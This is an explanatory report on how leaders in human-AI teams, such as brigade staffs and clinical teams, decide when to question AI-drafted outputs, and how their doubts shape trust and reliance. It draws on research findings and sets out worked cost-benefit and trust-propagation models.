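# Trust and communication in human-AI teams when leaders question automated outputs

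## What it means to question an AI output in a team, and whose trust is involved

A human-AI team is two or more people who depend on one another in a task and use at least one AI system in it. Hospital wards, aircraft crews, military staffs and offices all have such teams. The AI may be a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options for a person to accept or reject, or a language model that drafts the summary, report or plan itself. Nichols (2026) reports in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* that 1.5 million people use GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service. Leaders of these teams receive work that their subordinates wrote only in part or not at all, and have to decide when to accept it and when to question it. How they do this affects the decision at hand and may also affect how much people trust the AI, the leader and one another. Each of these kinds of trust can change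 without the others.

### A drafted order and a commander's question

At the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana, where US Army brigades rehearse for combat, a plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while a tool transcribed his
 words. Half an hour later, an AI system had turned the transcript into a first draft of a brigade operations order in the format that Army doctrine requires. Three officers on that staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, describe this in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

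A commander who reads such a draft has good reason to ask the staff how they know it is right. Over the planning cycle, the three officers saw AI outputs that misnamed units, inverted phase lines (lines on the map that units use to pace a movement), made up control measures with believable names, and got march times wrong by between half an hour and an hour. Nothing in the polished text marked these passages as doubtful. The officers write that the section chiefs caught the errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated. This is a staff's account of its own work, and it gives no count of the errors or of any the chiefs missed.

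### Four acts of questioning

The commander could mean several things by "how do you know?", and each asks something different of the staff.

One way to question an output is to ask for its source, for example whether a control measure came from the division's order, the plans officer's talk, or neither. The answer takes seconds if someone has kept the documents, and it commits nobody to a view of the plan. The source must be outside the tool, and asking the AI to explain itself is a weaker check. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information from language models, cites studies in which explanations made people rely more on AI without making them better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

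Ordering a check goes further, because it gives somebody work. For example, an officer might recalculate the march times from the map and report back. This takes time, and the draft may turn out to have been right. A check is weak evidence of whether the leader believes the output, because careful people also check things they believe. Someone does need to be responsible for the check, and Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie recommend that a brigade name a validator for each class of product before it adopts the tools.

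An override is a decision to act against an AI output, as when the commander moves the departure an hour earlier than the draft has it. A failed check may lead to an override, but a leader can also override on judgement alone, and can be wrong to do so. Some overrides do not imply that the AI made a mistake. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) writes as a Marine Corps planner at U.S. Forces Japan, where the staff used language models in live campaign planning. He argues that analysing data cannot determine priority among competing objectives, so someone with authority has to assert it. A commander who reorders the objectives in an AI draft is therefore making a choice that checking the draft could not settle.

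The commander's remark about never having trusted these things expresses general distrust of the system. It gives the staff no line to check and no task, and it does not change the quality of the draft. It is easy to confuse with a limit on use. Colonel Ryan Bell, whose brigade went through the same training centre in April 2026, told reporters that his staff sections each had their own AI bots but that the brigade "didn't use AI for course of action development". According to Breaking Defense (2026), his reason was that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space. Whether or not he is right, the restriction applies only to that task and is based on a stated weakness.

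A questioning norm is a team's shared expectation about when someone must challenge or check an AI output, who does it, and how. When a team has one, the commander's question is routine and the staff can tell what they need to do in response. Without one, subordinates have to guess, and they may hear a request for a source as an accusation or an instruction to stop using the tool.

What counts as a good answer to a leader's question depends on the output. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, contrasts software that identifies a tank with software that drafts a course of action. An operator can check the tank identification against the sensor data, and over many cases the system builds a record that gives grounds for trust. The operator has nothing to check the course of action against, because nobody can know in advance whether it will work. Even the outcome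 is limited evidence of the plan's quality, because a plan that failed may still have been the best available, and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. People then tend to judge the output by whether it agrees with their experience, which Pfaff warns can reinforce their existing biases.

So the commander's question has two parts. The staff can look up or compute unit names, march times and control measures. It can't settle whether the plan is good in the same way, and an honest staff would show what the plan assumes and where it would fail. Denzel wants staffs to do this visibly, by presenting AI-generated framings with an analysis of where each one fails. He has seen staffs treat a coherent AI recommendation as an acceptable substitute for a decision.

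### Who trusts whom

The drafting tool is only one of the things that people in the brigade have to trust.

Each person has different grounds for trusting the AI. The plans officer spoke the words that went into the transcript and would notice a distortion. A battalion commander who receives the finished order has no memory of those words to compare it with, and may not know which paragraphs the AI drafted.

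Subordinates also may or may not trust the leader. A captain who has not verified the march times must decide whether to say so. The authority gradient, the difference in power between leader and subordinates, can make this hard to admit. Psychological safety, the team members' shared belief that they can raise doubts and errors without punishment or embarrassment, makes it easier. The leader also trusts subordinates to have read what they hand over. Mission command, the military practice in which commanders state the intent and subordinates decide how to carry it out, depends heavily on this trust because the commander will not be there when the battalion acts.

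Peers trust one another too. The intelligence officer, for example, assumes that the fire support officer has checked the fires paragraph. If each assumes that the other has read the whole order, perhaps nobody has read all of it.

Finally, everyone has some degree of trust in the organisation or organisations that supplied the system. Denzel's planners reached Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through a military platform, Maven Smart System, and tried models from several companies through another, Ask Sage. *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open research question whether anyone can separate trust in an AI from trust in the people behind it, including the developer and the manager who brought the system into the team. If the commander introduced the drafting tool, a researcher may find it hard to tell a staff officer's doubts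 about the tool from doubts about the commander, and the officer might too.

People look for different things in each of these relations. A common model in psychology, which Tielman and colleagues adopt, breaks trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (whether the other party means well by me) and integrity (whether they keep to principles I recognise). A question about the march times is on its face about the ability of the tool or the captain, but the captain may hear it as a question about integrity, about whether they really checked the times or just passed them on.

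In *Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams*, Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues (2024) add that people trust each pair of members and the team as a whole, as well as each individual member. For example, an officer can trust a colleague and trust the drafting tool, but not trust that colleague with the tool. The framework also includes trust held by AI agents, though Ulfert and colleagues grant that an AI's trust is ultimately a variable in a computation. They also suggest that one nurse's distrust of an AI may affect how far a doctor trusts it. This would be trust contagion, the spread of one person's trust or distrust in an AI to other people. These ideas are theoretical. Their search for work on mutual or team-wide trust in human-AI teams returned 186 articles, of which only four qualified, including two experiments.

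### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. This distinction goes back to a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, and most of the field's vocabulary depends on it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) repeats the review's definition of trust.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The attitude that another party will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose | A section chief expects the drafting tool to get unit names right |
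| Reliance | Acting on an AI output | The chief sends the paragraph out as it stands |
| Calibrated trust | Trust that matches how reliable the trusted party is on the task at hand | The chief trusts the tool with formatting, where it does well, and not with march times, where it does badly |
| Over-reliance | Accepting an AI output that is wrong | A nurse gives the incorrect medication that the system suggested |
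| Under-reliance | Rejecting an AI output that is right | A nurse ignores a correct suggestion |
| Automation bias | The tendency to follow an automated system without looking for, or in spite of, contrary evidence | The two rows below give one example of each kind of error |
| Error of omission | Missing a problem because the system did not raise it | A doctor overlooks a lesion that the software left unmarked |
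| Error of commission | Doing the wrong thing because the system recommended it | A pilot shuts down the engine that the system names, though the gauges point to the other |
| Algorithm aversion | The tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when one knows it to be better than the alternative | A planner keeps using personal estimates after seeing that the software's are closer |

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe single outcomes, whereas automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies in people. One wrong acceptance does not establish a bias, since a careful person with no sign of trouble may also accept a wrong output. To show automation bias, one must show that contrary evidence was available and that the person did not look for it or did not act on it. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) argues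 from military theory, starting with Clausewitz, and describes the bias in commanders as deference replacing judgement.

Trust is also only one cause of reliance. In Lee and See's account, trust and self-confidence together shape what a person intends to do, and workload and task demands then help determine what they do. A staff officer twenty hours into a planning cycle may send a draft from a tool they distrust, while one with more time may rewrite everything from a tool they trust. Reliance can also be partial. In the U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force*, a writer recalls that the team kept one sentence of the three paragraphs a tool produced. High trust also need not reflect any assessment of the system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a paper on measurement, notes that someone may place great trust in a system simply because it agrees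 with them. An observer can therefore be wrong to infer trust from behaviour, or behaviour from a trust questionnaire.

Tielman and colleagues define distrust as the belief that someone may not act in one's interest. A newcomer to the tool may lack trust without distrusting it, because they have no view yet. The National Academies committee cites evidence that trust and distrust are related but separate constructs rather than two ends of one scale. If so, a leader can remove a reason for distrust without giving anyone a reason to trust.

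The usual goal is to calibrate trust, which is better than maximizing it. Tielman and colleagues describe calibration as bringing perceived trustworthiness into line with actual trustworthiness, upward or downward. When a person and an AI tend to fail on the same cases, knowing exactly when the AI fails does not help much, because the person would get those cases wrong too. The National Academies report makes this point by citing Erin Chiou and John Lee, who add that it can make sense to rely on an AI that performs worse than a person would if doing so frees the person for something more important. The Fort Polk staff did something similar when they let a tool do the drafting and spent the time on the plan.

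### Why findings about "human-AI teams" do not add up to one body of evidence

Many papers with "human-AI team" in the title study one person with one AI, so there is nobody else for that person to lead, or to reassure or offend by questioning the AI's output.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, measured the problem in September 2026 by reading 86 papers in full. They started with a map of 419 titles and abstracts, took from it 57 papers that an earlier audit had collected, and added 29 to fill gaps in settings such as clinics, classrooms and workplaces. They chose papers for variety, so their counts do not show how common each kind of study is outside these 86.

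Based on their titles and abstracts, 74 papers appeared to be core evidence, meaning they reported direct findings about people working with AI in an identifiable arrangement. After full reading, 36 of them no longer qualified. Sixteen were useful only for explaining a mechanism, twelve were reviews or theory, and in eight the coders could not tell who was working with whom. Full reading also added four papers to the core group, bringing the total to 42.

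Terms such as teamwork, collaboration or coordination did not reliably distinguish studies of pairs from studies of several people working as peers. Of the 27 studies of pairs, 14 used such terms to describe their outcomes, as did 20 of the 23 studies of peers. Shi and colleagues give two medical examples. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, physicians and nurses worked with an AI agent in simulated four-person intensive care teams. Researchers could observe a nurse speaking up to a doctor only in the intensive care study.

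Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This is a serious gap for a study of leadership, because staff cannot challenge a recommendation that only the commander sees, and their silence means something different when everyone can see it. Shi and colleagues point out that a visible record that helps peers keep track of each other's work can become surveillance once someone with authority over them can read it. Authority was also hard to code. Before the team resolved its disagreements, one pair of trained coders agreed on who held authority in 5 of the 15 papers they could compare, and another pair agreed in 6 of 10. Some of the labels behind these counts are therefore judgement calls, although every core paper stated its human arrangement explicitly.

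In the same audit, Shi and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort the papers without the full texts. Over four runs, the models agreed unanimously on the human arrangement in 59 papers, but 20 of those answers contradicted the full-text labels. The models were especially likely to miss groups of several people. When staff run an AI draft through a second model, the result is a weak check if both models work from the same limited material.

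*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, July 2026) applies categories that psychologists use for human teams to the research on human-AI teams. It sorts 54 experiments from 53 papers by how members depend on each other, whether roles are interchangeable, who leads and how communication flows. In 34 papers the "team" was one human and one AI. The largest cluster, with 18 studies, is called the AI Assistant. In these studies software recommends and a person decides, as when someone labels pictures of dogs with a model's suggestion on the screen. Eleven studies had three or more members with different roles, such as a human pilot and photographer flying reconnaissance with an AI navigator. Six had pairs that could not finish the task without each other. In four, a person and an AI did the same job side by side, mostly in video games, and in three a larger group did so, such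 as people answering quiz questions together with an AI.

Hughes and Habli conclude that a finding from one type of human-AI team is unlikely to carry over to a type that shares few of its features. This applies particularly to findings about leadership, because in the AI Assistant studies the person in charge is in charge of the software. No study in their set had a leader from outside the team. Their tables show that members shared or rotated leadership in every experiment with two or more people, and that a single designated leader appeared only where one person worked with AI alone. No experiment in the set had a commander, senior doctor or manager ask subordinates how they knew the AI was right. The search covered papers up to April 2025 that used the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, so it may have missed experiments under other names, such as "human-autonomy teaming".

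## Deciding which AI outputs to check and how thoroughly

A staff with an AI drafting tool can produce more text in a morning than its members can verify in a day. If a leader orders them to check all of it, they will probably skim much of it. A questioning norm therefore has to specify which outputs need a careful check and what kind of check they need.

### A rule for when to check

Suppose an AI tool has drafted a march table and the commander is deciding whether to have an officer recalculate it. Let p be the chance that the table is wrong and L the loss from acting on a wrong table. If nobody checks it, the expected loss is p·L.

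A check costs c, which includes the delay as well as the work. It catches an error with probability d, so an expected loss of p·(1−d)·L remains. The checker may also reject a table that was right. Call the chance of that f, and the resulting loss M, for example because the battalion sets off an hour too early. The expected loss with a check is then c + p·(1−d)·L + (1−p)·f·M. This is smaller than p·L when

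p·d·L > c + (1−p)·f·M

The left side is the loss that the check prevents, and the right side is what is spent on it. Both sides have to be in the same unit, such as hours or money.

As an invented example, let d = 0.7, L = 100, f = 0.05, M = 40 and c = 2. If p is 0.10, the check prevents a loss of 7.0 and adds a loss of 3.8, so it is worthwhile. If p is 0.02, it prevents a loss of 1.4 and adds a loss of 3.96, so the team should use the table unchecked. The break-even point is p = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M), here 4/72, or about 0.056.

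The break-even point depends heavily on the stakes and on the share of errors the check catches. If L is 1,000, the check is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.006. If L stays at 100 but the check catches only half as many errors (d = 0.35), p has to be above about 0.11.

Leaders can use the same arithmetic to decide how thorough a check should be. A quick check might have d = 0.4, f = 0.01 and c = 0.5, and a thorough one d = 0.9, f = 0.05 and c = 6. If p = 0.10, L = 100 and M = 40, the quick check has a net gain of 3.1 and the thorough one 1.2. If L rises to 1,000, the quick check has a net gain of 39 and the thorough one 82.

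### Where the numbers come from

Staff will not know these quantities precisely, but rough guesses are often enough because the two sides of the rule may be far apart.

The leader is usually best placed to judge L and M, since both depend on the mission and on whether the team can undo a mistake. M is easy to forget because teams rarely re-examine an output they have rejected. The people who do the checking know c.

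A team can measure d with the periodic blind tests that Stein (2026) recommends in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a paper on nuclear safety review. Someone inserts errors on purpose and counts how many the reviewers find. If the test also includes sound outputs, the share that reviewers reject gives f, and a log of overrides can add to that estimate later. The tests need repeating because d can fall. Stein warns that an aid that is right 95% of the time may do its worst damage after users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. He argues from evidence in other fields, since nuclear regulators have little experience with such tools so far.

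The value of p has to fit the kind of output being checked, and a single accuracy figure for the whole system helps little. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people, each working alone, to judge whether strangers earned more than $80,000 a year. People without AI scored 78.0%. Those who saw predictions from a model that was right 80% of the time scored 79.0%, or 79.6% if they knew its accuracy in advance. Neither gain was significant. Scores rose to 82.5% when each prediction came with the model's confidence, and to 81.5% when it came with the model's accuracy on similar people.

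People who saw these case-by-case figures also followed some of the model's errors more often than people who saw only the prediction. These were the errors with misleadingly high figures, which made up half of the model's errors because the researchers had picked the cases that way. A brigade could get a measure similar to the accuracy on similar cases by keeping separate error rates for unit names and march times, as long as it counts the errors itself.

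### How often models guess

For facts that a language model supplies from memory, p depends heavily on the model. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test by the independent benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of answering partially or declining.

The rates for leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, a setting that lets the model reason for longer. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

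The hallucination rate differs from p because it leaves out the questions that the model got right. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers half of the other 40 wrongly and leaves the rest unanswered, so 20 of its 80 answers, or 25%, are wrong. The second answers only 4% of the 40 wrongly, so fewer than 3% of its answers are wrong. With the invented losses above, checking would be worthwhile for the first model's answers but not for the second's, even though both models get the same number of questions right.

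These questions are hard, and models answer them from memory. A tool that works from a division's written order may have quite different error rates, which the team can learn only by running its own tests. Estimates also go out of date. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. A year later, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, answered 79% correctly on a new version, after the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

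### What agreement between AIs is worth

Asking a second AI is quick, so c is low. The value of this check depends on how often the second AI gives a different answer when the first one is wrong.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of items. A second model with the same error rate but unrelated errors will get about 90% of the first model's mistakes right, so d is about 0.9. If the staff instead ask the same model again and it repeats 80% of its mistakes, d is 0.2. In the invented example with p at 0.10, asking the same model again prevents a loss of 2.0 but costs 3.8.

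Models from different companies can also share mistakes if they work from the same material, as the two in the audit by Shi and colleagues did. People can have the same problem. Two captains who have read only the AI's summary of an order will both miss whatever the summary left out.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) reports on two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players formed nine teams of peers. Each team first agreed on its own answer, then saw answers from two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, before settling on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, compared with 59.4% for an AI picked at random.

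The researchers examined 682 cases in which a team revised its answer and had a real choice to make. In 55% of them, the two AIs agreed and the team adopted their shared answer, which was right every time. Agreement is less safe than this result suggests, because the analysis excluded cases in which the team and both AIs were all wrong.

In most of the remaining 307 cases, the players relied on their own knowledge of the subject, and 90.9% of those choices were right. In the few cases where they relied on the AIs' confidence scores, 54.5% of their choices were right, about the same as the 50.0% for choices that looked random.

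Gor and colleagues also measured under-reliance, meaning here that a team kept a wrong answer although at least one AI offered the right one. The rate was 3.9% overall, 0.7% when the AIs agreed with each other, and 6.2% when they disagreed. It rose to 64.5% (20 of 31 cases) when one AI repeated the team's mistake and the other had the right answer. With so few cases, the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is very large. Over-reliance was rarer, at 1.7%, though teams gave up a right answer in 8 of the 62 cases where neither AI supported it.

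The risk for a staff therefore comes when a second AI confirms what people already think. A leader could ask what information the staff and the AI both relied on, and whether anyone has checked anything else. Disagreement between AIs helps show people what to check, but the quiz players did best when they used their own knowledge to resolve it.

### Kinds of check

| Check | What someone does | What it can catch | Main weakness |
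|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing sources | Opens the document behind each claim | Invented names, wrong figures, misquotations | Misses what the AI left out, and errors in the source itself |
| Second model | Gives the task to a different model, preferably with different material | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Shared mistakes look like confirmation |
| Deciding first | Writes down an answer before seeing the AI's | Plausible errors that a reader would otherwise accept | People may abandon a right answer when the AI disagrees |
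| Independent human work | Does the task from the original material without AI | Omissions and a wrong approach, as well as wrong details | Slow, and the person may also be wrong |

Tracing is a sensible first check for most facts in a draft. It takes little effort and rarely leads anyone to reject a correct statement, because reviewers can compare the statement with the document. Stein wants each AI-generated finding linked to the requirement, document or factual claim it depends on. He adds that these links can expose one error behind several findings, which reviewers would miss if they checked each finding separately.

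Citations help only when someone checks them. In the quiz tournaments, players tended to choose explanations that contained quotation marks, although these were only a weak sign that the answer was right. Teams were 12% more likely to drop a wrong answer when explanations cited specific clues in the question, which players had in front of them and could compare with the explanation.

A fluent explanation offers less protection against AI errors when people have nothing to compare it with. Stein cites a randomized study in which clinicians judged written cases with the help of an AI model. A systematically biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

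Having a person decide before seeing the AI's answer takes more resources, since that person must be able to do the task. Stein would require it only for conclusions that matter for safety, where preventing an undetected error justifies the extra resources. It leaves a record of what the person thought before the AI could influence them, but they may still abandon a good answer after seeing the AI's.

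Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people working alone would change their answers when a robot disagreed with them. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as showing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to say whether it had been marked as showing enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Their initial accuracy was 72.1% in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second. After the robot disagreed, it was 53.8% and 41.3%.

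These participants had no evidence to recheck, because the mark was gone and the robot gave no reasons. They were also unsure to begin with, and those who gave way had been less confident than those who did not. The quiz players knew their subject and seldom gave up a right answer. A team that uses this kind of check should agree beforehand that someone will look at the evidence when the person and the AI disagree. Otherwise the check may only delay the person's deferring to the AI by a few minutes.

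Independent human work takes the most effort of the four checks and is the only one that reliably starts from a fresh view of the problem. An officer who has read the AI's draft can still review it usefully, but can no longer work independently of it. Adding more readers of the same draft may help little. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag.

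### When to show the AI's answer

If it helps to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, then when that answer appears should matter. Baker, Hinton and colleagues studied this over very short times in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (May 2026). Seventeen people, each working alone, watched a dim landscape from a simulated drone and had two and a half seconds to decide whether an object was a target. An AI coloured a marker over the object red for a target and blue for a non-target. In some blocks the colour appeared at once and was right 78% of the time. In others it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90% of the time.

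When the AI was wrong, people were right in 50.2% of cases with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues think the delay let people look at the object for themselves before the colour appeared. That is plausible, but the slow AI was also more reliable, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of speed.

The researchers then combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight. When the AI was wrong, these teams were right 74.1% of the time with the fast AI and 100% of the time with the slow one. The researchers attribute this to instant advice pushing people into the same mistakes, which pooling their answers could not cancel out. The result gives weak support for having staff members write down their own estimates before seeing the AI's. The participants never spoke to one another, and the 100% figure rests on roughly fifteen trials, since the slow AI was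 wrong on a tenth of about 150.

### Starting with full checks and reducing them

When a tool is new, nobody knows p, and each check also helps to estimate it. This justifies more checking at first than the rule would require for a familiar tool.

People left to their own judgement tend to get the timing wrong. The quiz teams could mute an AI that kept answering wrongly, and eight of the nine gained points by doing so. But 73% of their decisions to mute came later than the best moment in hindsight, and 18% came much too early. A schedule set in advance avoids some of these errors.

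Utah adopted such a schedule in October 2026 for a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. Physicians review its work in three stages (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, they review decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits L.

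If reviewers find no errors in 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases with no errors found, the upper limit is about 0.6%. If the reviewers catch only 70% of errors, these limits rise to about 4.3% and 0.9%. In the invented example, where checking is worthwhile if the error rate is above 5.6%, 100 cases with no errors found would be enough to stop checking every case. If the loss were ten times as large, even 500 would be too few.

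Reviewing a decision afterwards can't prevent the first harm. It suits reversible decisions, such as prescribing a skin cream, but is a poor substitute for prior approval when the decision is to fire a missile. The weekly sample is useful for detecting changes, for instance after a model update.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) includes a safety protocol that the AI company submitted, and the state expressly declines to endorse the technology. Utah already had a pilot in which another company's AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random. Counting by class makes sense because a good record with one kind of drug is little evidence about another.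 The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) answers a letter raising concerns about that pilot, signed by 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board.

A brigade could use the same approach. The validator might recalculate every AI-drafted march table during the first exercise and a random few in the next, then return to full checks when the software changes. The right numbers would depend on the brigade's own losses and error rates.

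### Checks for teams that have no time

In a cockpit or an air defence crew, pausing to check may be more dangerous than the error. The rule accounts for this because c includes delay. If delay raises c from 2 to 8 in the invented example, the break-even point rises from 5.6% to 13.9%, and a leader who would have checked at p = 0.10 should now act without checking. But crews can do much of the checking before the moment of decision, when they have more time.

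A staff can run the tool on orders from past exercises, where the right answers are known, to estimate p for each kind of output. It can also load the division's list of units and control measures beforehand, so that ordinary software can check the names in a draft against the list within seconds. A planner can decide first by working out in advance that the march should take three to four hours, and then see at once that a draft allowing two is wrong. If such preparation cuts the cost of a check at the critical moment to 0.5, the break-even point falls to about 3.5%.

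The leader can also decide in advance which outputs the team will act on without checking and which tasks it will not give to the AI, as Colonel Bell's brigade did with courses of action. This preparation matters most for crews with only seconds to act. Stein cites an analysis of the 2003 Patriot missile friendly-fire incidents and points to training that had put too little emphasis on independent verification.

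All of this is still necessary when reviewers have more time. Stein notes that reviewers who have months may gradually stop looking at the underlying evidence, or assume that a colleague has checked it.

Preparation helps least when the situation is unlike any of the test cases, because the error rates from those cases may not apply. The crew then needs a default the leader chose beforehand, such as holding fire until a second sensor confirms the target. The default can also lead to a loss, which is M if the AI was right.

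## Voicing doubt as a leader, and how it spreads

When a commander tells someone to recalculate a march table, everyone in the room hears it. The order may change some people's minds about the tool that drafted the table, and some will repeat it to people who were not there.

Researchers have studied this kind of trust contagion almost entirely among peers. No published experiment appears to vary how a leader questions an AI and then measure what subordinates think and do. Theory is also limited. The National Academies committee judged that trust depends partly on reputation and even gossip, but the model of trust in its report covers only two parties. Most of what follows therefore draws on studies of peers and on mathematical models. Rank might make a leader's doubt spread further than a peer's, and it might also make subordinates repeat the doubt without believing it.

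### How doubt passes between teammates

*Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 36 people who had worked in three-member human-AI teams. They were asked how people reacted when a teammate, human or AI, spread trust or distrust in an AI teammate. Contagion depended a good deal on the person spreading it, and someone the others found trustworthy could speed it up. The interviews help show how people explain their reactions, but they can't measure how much anyone's trust changed.

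*You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and De Jong, 2025) reports two studies of whether a human teammate's trust in an AI influences an employee's own. In an online experiment, people with work experience judged the trustworthiness of an AI without a body. An observational study, with rewards at stake, examined how people behaved towards an AI with a body. In both studies, the teammate's trust strongly predicted the employee's, but this link vanished when employees thought the teammate less trustworthy. The online experiment is better evidence that one person influenced the other, since two people in the observational study may have agreed simply because they had watched the same machine.

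If the same holds for leaders, staff will adopt a respected commander's doubts whether or not the doubts are correct, and may ignore a real fault found by a commander they do not respect.

Distrust also seems to spread more easily than trust. In a separate laboratory experiment, Duan and colleagues linked pairs of teams that flew simulated drone reconnaissance from different parts of the United States. Each team had two people and one AI. Distrust of the AI spread more readily than trust both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their view of the AI largely by working with it, but they were more vulnerable to word-of-mouth distrust between teams. They also judged the person spreading the view more favourably if that person was on their own team. The experiment had only 40 participants, in ten linked pairs of teams, so its finer distinctions need to be replicated.

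In a brigade, the plans section works with the drafting tool every day, while the battalions receive the orders it drafts and hear stories about it. A commander's offhand remark may therefore affect the battalions' trust in the tool much more than the plans section's.

One experiment controlled what a teammate said about the AI. In *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025), 42 participants played a resource allocation game with an AI and a confederate, who posed as a participant but was trained by the researchers to express high, neutral or low trust. The researchers studied how much people adopted each other's vocabulary. Less trust went with more mirroring, which the researchers interpret as a response to uncertainty. If a commander calls a tool "flaky" and three officers then call it flaky too, their comments may not be three independent judgments.

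### A model of trust passing from one person to another

Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) had already written equations for this kind of influence in *Enabling Team of Teams*. In their trust inference and propagation model, one person's trust in one robot changes with the person's own experience and with what a colleague reports.

The model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones. Expected trust is

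α / (α + β)

so someone with 8 good experiences and 2 bad ones has an expected trust of 0.80. The rating that this person gives on a particular day may be a little higher or lower. Guo and colleagues treat it as a draw from a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on α and β. More experience makes the curve narrower. With totals of 8 and 2 its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.12. With 80 and 20 it is about 0.04, although expected trust is still 0.80.

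The person's own experience adds to the totals. If the robot gets a share r of a session's tasks right,

α rises by s·r, and β rises by u·(1 − r)

Here s is the weight the person gives to success, and u is the weight they give to failure. Earlier research on trust in automation indicates that failures usually count for more.

A colleague's report has its effect through the gap between the two people's views. Let T be the listener's trust in the robot, C the trust that the colleague reports, and k the listener's trust in the colleague. Then

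if C is below T, β rises by w·k·(T − C)

if C is above T, α rises by w·k·(C − T)

where w is the weight for second-hand experience, which can also differ between good news and bad. A report that matches what the listener already thinks changes nothing. Neither does a report from someone the listener does not trust at all, which fits what Erengin and colleagues found.

### What a commander's remark costs in the model

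Suppose a captain has had 8 good experiences with a drafting tool and 2 bad ones, so the captain's trust in it is 0.80. The commander, whom the captain trusts at 0.9, says the tool is hardly worth using, which amounts to reporting a trust of 0.3. With w = 5, β rises by 5 × 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 2.25, and the captain's trust falls to 8 / 12.25, or 0.65.

Trust is 0.80 when α is four times β. If a perfect session adds 1 to α, it takes four perfect sessions to offset each unit added to β and nine to offset the remark.

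If the commander points to one wrong march time and the captain counts it as a single failure (u = 1), trust falls to 8/11, or about 0.73, and recovers after four perfect sessions. The table shows some variations.

| What the commander does | Captain's trust afterwards | Perfect sessions to return to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Faults one output | 0.73 | 4 |
| Reports a trust of 0.3 in the tool | 0.65 | 9 |
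| Reports 0.3, but the captain trusts the commander at only 0.4 | 0.73 | 4 |
| Reports 0.3 three times before the captain next uses the tool | 0.53 | 21 |
| Reports 0.3 to a captain with 4 good experiences and 1 bad | 0.55 | 9 |
| Reports 0.3 to a captain with 80 good experiences and 20 bad | 0.78 | 9 |

All the weights are invented. Guo and colleagues tested the model, which has no term for rank, on peers. A commander's rank might raise w, or it might make the captain say 0.65 while still believing 0.80, and the equations do not distinguish between these two cases.

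The advantage of faulting a single output also depends on the weights. If the captain counts a failure three times as heavily as a success, one wrong march time lowers trust to 0.62 and takes twelve perfect sessions to offset, which is worse than the effect of the general remark. Faulting one output harms trust less only when u is smaller than w·k·(T − C). Still, the captain can look at the march time and decide how much it matters.

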